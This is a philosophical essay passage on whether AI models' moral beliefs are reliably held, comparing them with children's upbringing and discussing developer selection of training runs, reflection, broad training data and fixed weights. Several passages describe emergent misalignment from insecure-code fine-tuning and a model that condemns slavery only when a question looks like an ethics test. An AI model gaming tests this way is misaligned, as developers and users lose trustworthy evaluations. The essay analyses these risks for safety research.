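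In practice, the influences on a child are far from independent, since parents, teachers and neighbours mostly share a culture. In a slaveholding town, they might well all accept slavery. A single company's decision can reflect many people's judgments, since many people may write its principles and rate its model's answers. Safety depends on how many separate mistakes it would take to produce a false verdict. A false verdict is easier to reach if a single team can rewrite the company's principles overnight than if several groups must agree. Similarly, a state that controls every school makes false verdicts easier for its children to reach.

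Central control also makes mistakes happen together. If each of a million people independently has a 5% chance of holding a false belief, about 50,000 will be wrong, and the rest can argue with them. If a million copies of a chatbot share one 5% chance, there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that all are. Each believer is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so no individual belief is less safe in the second, but when the chatbot is wrong, no copy is left to object.

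When one developer controls a model that advises millions of people, a mistake in the model's beliefs can do more harm and is harder to find. These are good reasons for concern, but they are separate from the claim that the model's beliefs aren't knowledge. The developer's control also lets it correct a mistake quickly. A developer that discovers its assistant excuses debt bondage could retrain it and replace every copy it hosts within weeks, whereas the Quakers of Pennsylvania took almost a century to turn against slavery. The developer can't retrain or replace copies that people have downloaded, because it no longer controls them.

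### Discarding unwanted runs

A developer can train several models, test them and release one that passes, whereas parents can't raise several versions of a child and keep the one with the best judgment. Suppose again that one seed in ten produces a model that excuses slavery, and that the developer's tests catch 95% of these models and never reject a good one. Of 1,000 models, 100 excuse slavery. The tests remove 95 of those, leaving 5 among the 905 that pass. Testing lowers the chance that a released model excuses slavery from 10% to about 0.6%.

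Selection works in this example because the developer already knows that slavery is wrong and builds that knowledge into its tests. The model's belief therefore depends less on the seed and more on the people who wrote the tests. An eighteenth-century developer with slaveholders on its staff might have thrown away the abolitionist models. Today this dependence doesn't threaten the belief about slavery, because hardly any company could easily have hired people who approve of it.

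Selection works much less well for beliefs about assisted dying. If half of the random seeds produce models that support it and half produce models that oppose it, and the developer keeps only those that support it, changing the seed can no longer reverse the released model's verdict. But if the developer's staff could as easily have chosen to keep only models that oppose it, the chance of the opposite verdict is still one half, and it now comes from the staff's decision instead of the seed. If the developer instead kept only models that decline to take a side, there would be no verdict to reverse.

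The tests could easily have been different. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's survey *Beyond Verdicts* covers 69 papers that test the moral competence of models. Of these, 52 compare the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid raters, and only 10 check whether reasonable people could accept a verdict. Almost all the ethical theories behind the tests are Western. A developer that relies on published tests is therefore selecting for agreement with a fairly narrow group of people, most of whom never expected their questions to be used to decide which model to release.

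Tests of this kind may also miss models that do well only on tests. Of the 69 papers, 66 use fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Snoswell and colleagues judge that only one paper makes the model pick out the morally relevant facts from raw information, while the others point them out in advance. A model could learn to condemn slavery whenever a question looks like an ethics test and still help an employer with the lifelong contract. If developers keep whichever training runs pass, they will tend to keep models like this along with the good ones.

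Early stopping is also a form of selection, because the developer saves copies of a model during training and keeps the latest one that still looks decent. How well this works depends on the test for decency. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 sentence endings, the scores agreed only moderately (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). The rates of 20% and 6% in the original experiment also show how much the result depends on the questions asked.

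### Repairing mistakes by reflection

Starting with false beliefs matters less if the believer can find her own mistakes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that models can find errors they picked up from training text, because "all the true things are connected in the world" and lies don't fit in. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that this idea is much less promising for values than for facts.

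True statements about a subject like geography support one another, so a believer can use some of them to fill gaps and correct mistakes in the rest. If a model has learned that Paris is west of Prague, it can work out that Prague is east of Paris, even if that never appeared in its training data. If one text puts Prague west of Paris, the contradiction reveals an error.

Queloz doubts that truths about value fit together so neatly. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that there are several distinct values, which often conflict and can't be measured in a common unit. Truthfulness and kindness, for example, can require opposite things of the same person at once. Noticing this conflict doesn't reveal an error in her beliefs, as noticing that she had placed Prague both east and west of Paris would. She has to judge which value matters more in this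 case, and she may rightly feel regret because the other still matters. A model that treated every such conflict as a mistake and removed it would end up with a worse picture of morality.

If Queloz is right, reflection helps least with the moral questions where it would be most useful, such as assisted dying. People on both sides of that debate care about a patient's choices and about protecting the vulnerable, and making their beliefs consistent doesn't settle how to weigh the two.

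The argument is weaker for slavery. The Germantown settlers who protested against slavery in 1688 appealed to the Golden Rule, which their slaveholding neighbours also professed. The inconsistency they found pointed to a real error, but a slaveholder could also remove it by deciding that the rule didn't cover slaves. Queloz similarly argues that someone who reasons consistently from one false belief about the facts can end up with many more. Emergent misalignment may be an example in ethics. If the account of characters is right, the misaligned model behaves quite coherently, but as the wrong character.

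None of this clearly favours people. Queloz thinks people have something models lack when choosing how to act, because the choice requires the agent's own judgment of what is most important to her, which nobody can make on her behalf. But if moral realism is true, whether assisted dying is wrong doesn't depend on who is asking, and consistency helps a person reflecting on that question no more than it helps a model.

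In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind tried something close to training a model by reflection. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that each one forced a choice between two duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred.

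After training, the model's verdicts on ambiguous moral choices were more consistent. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. Its judgment did not improve on the other measures. When either party to a quarrel told the story, the model sided with the teller about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%). It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Its accuracy on fables with an agreed moral fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

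The experiment used one small model and a single training run for each version of the method, though two variants gave the same general pattern. The model also learned only from its own opinion of its own arguments, which people who reflect well seldom do. Woolman, for example, argued with slaveholders in their homes, and they argued back. A model might improve more if it had to answer objections from people with other views.

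### Text from many places and times

A child can grow up without ever hearing the view that would have corrected her. Suppose one adult in ten in her society thinks slavery is wrong, and she learns her morals from twenty adults. If those adults were chosen at random, there would be a 12% chance that none of them held that view. In practice the chance would be much higher, because people who agree tend to live near one another.

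A general-purpose model is almost never limited to the opinions of one town, as a person can be by accident of birth. Its training text includes writing by abolitionists, former slaves and slaveholders, and both Indonesian and Swedish opinions on abortion. When a moral error survives mainly because people haven't heard the objections to it, this wider exposure makes a model's belief safer than that of a person with a sheltered upbringing.

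If nine-tenths of the training text defends slavery, a model may learn the abolitionist's arguments and still accept the majority view, and raters may push it further that way. Broad text also includes a great deal by and about malicious people, and the character account of emergent misalignment implies that this is why a model can turn malicious. Zhang and colleagues found some support for the idea that fine-tuning revives tendencies from pretraining. On two larger sets of questions, misaligned models tended to give their most harmful answers to questions that the model before fine-tuning also answered harmfully, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.3. So although broad text protects a model from narrow-mindedness, it also seems to give the model more harmful tendencies that bad fine-tuning can revive.

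### Fixed weights and repeated tests

As long as a developer leaves a released model's weights unchanged, the model's beliefs have a protection that no human belief has. A persuasive user may talk the model out of a verdict, but only for that conversation. Persuasion can have lasting effects on people. A man who spends a year among friends who excuse cruelty may come home excusing it too, and his family can't reset him to his earlier beliefs.

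Fixed weights protect a model's beliefs only until the model is replaced. Adults are quite stable without this protection, and companies replace their models far more often than most adults change their moral views. Someone who has used the same chatbot for three years may have been talking to several different models. If the condemnation of slavery is safe in each of them, that is because each training run was likely to produce it, not because the weights were fixed.

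The more valuable advantage is that developers can repeat a training run and examine the result before anyone relies on it. A single run can miss a problem, as with Llama-3.1-70B, where the effect of insecure code was clear with only one of the two seeds. If a batch of data ruins half of all runs, a developer who tries it once has an even chance of missing the danger, while one who tries it four times with different seeds has about a 6% chance. Fine-tuning is inexpensive enough for many developers to do this with each new batch, and they can ask every resulting model about cruelty, slavery and debt bondage as well as about code.

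A test improves the safety of a belief only if the developer acts on the result and would not easily have skipped the test. Suppose two companies release equally good models. One never releases a model until it has passed its tests, while the other ran tests this time only because a deadline slipped. The second company could easily have released whatever its first training run produced. Its model may give all the right answers, but those answers are less safe than the first company's, even though questioning the models would not reveal the difference.
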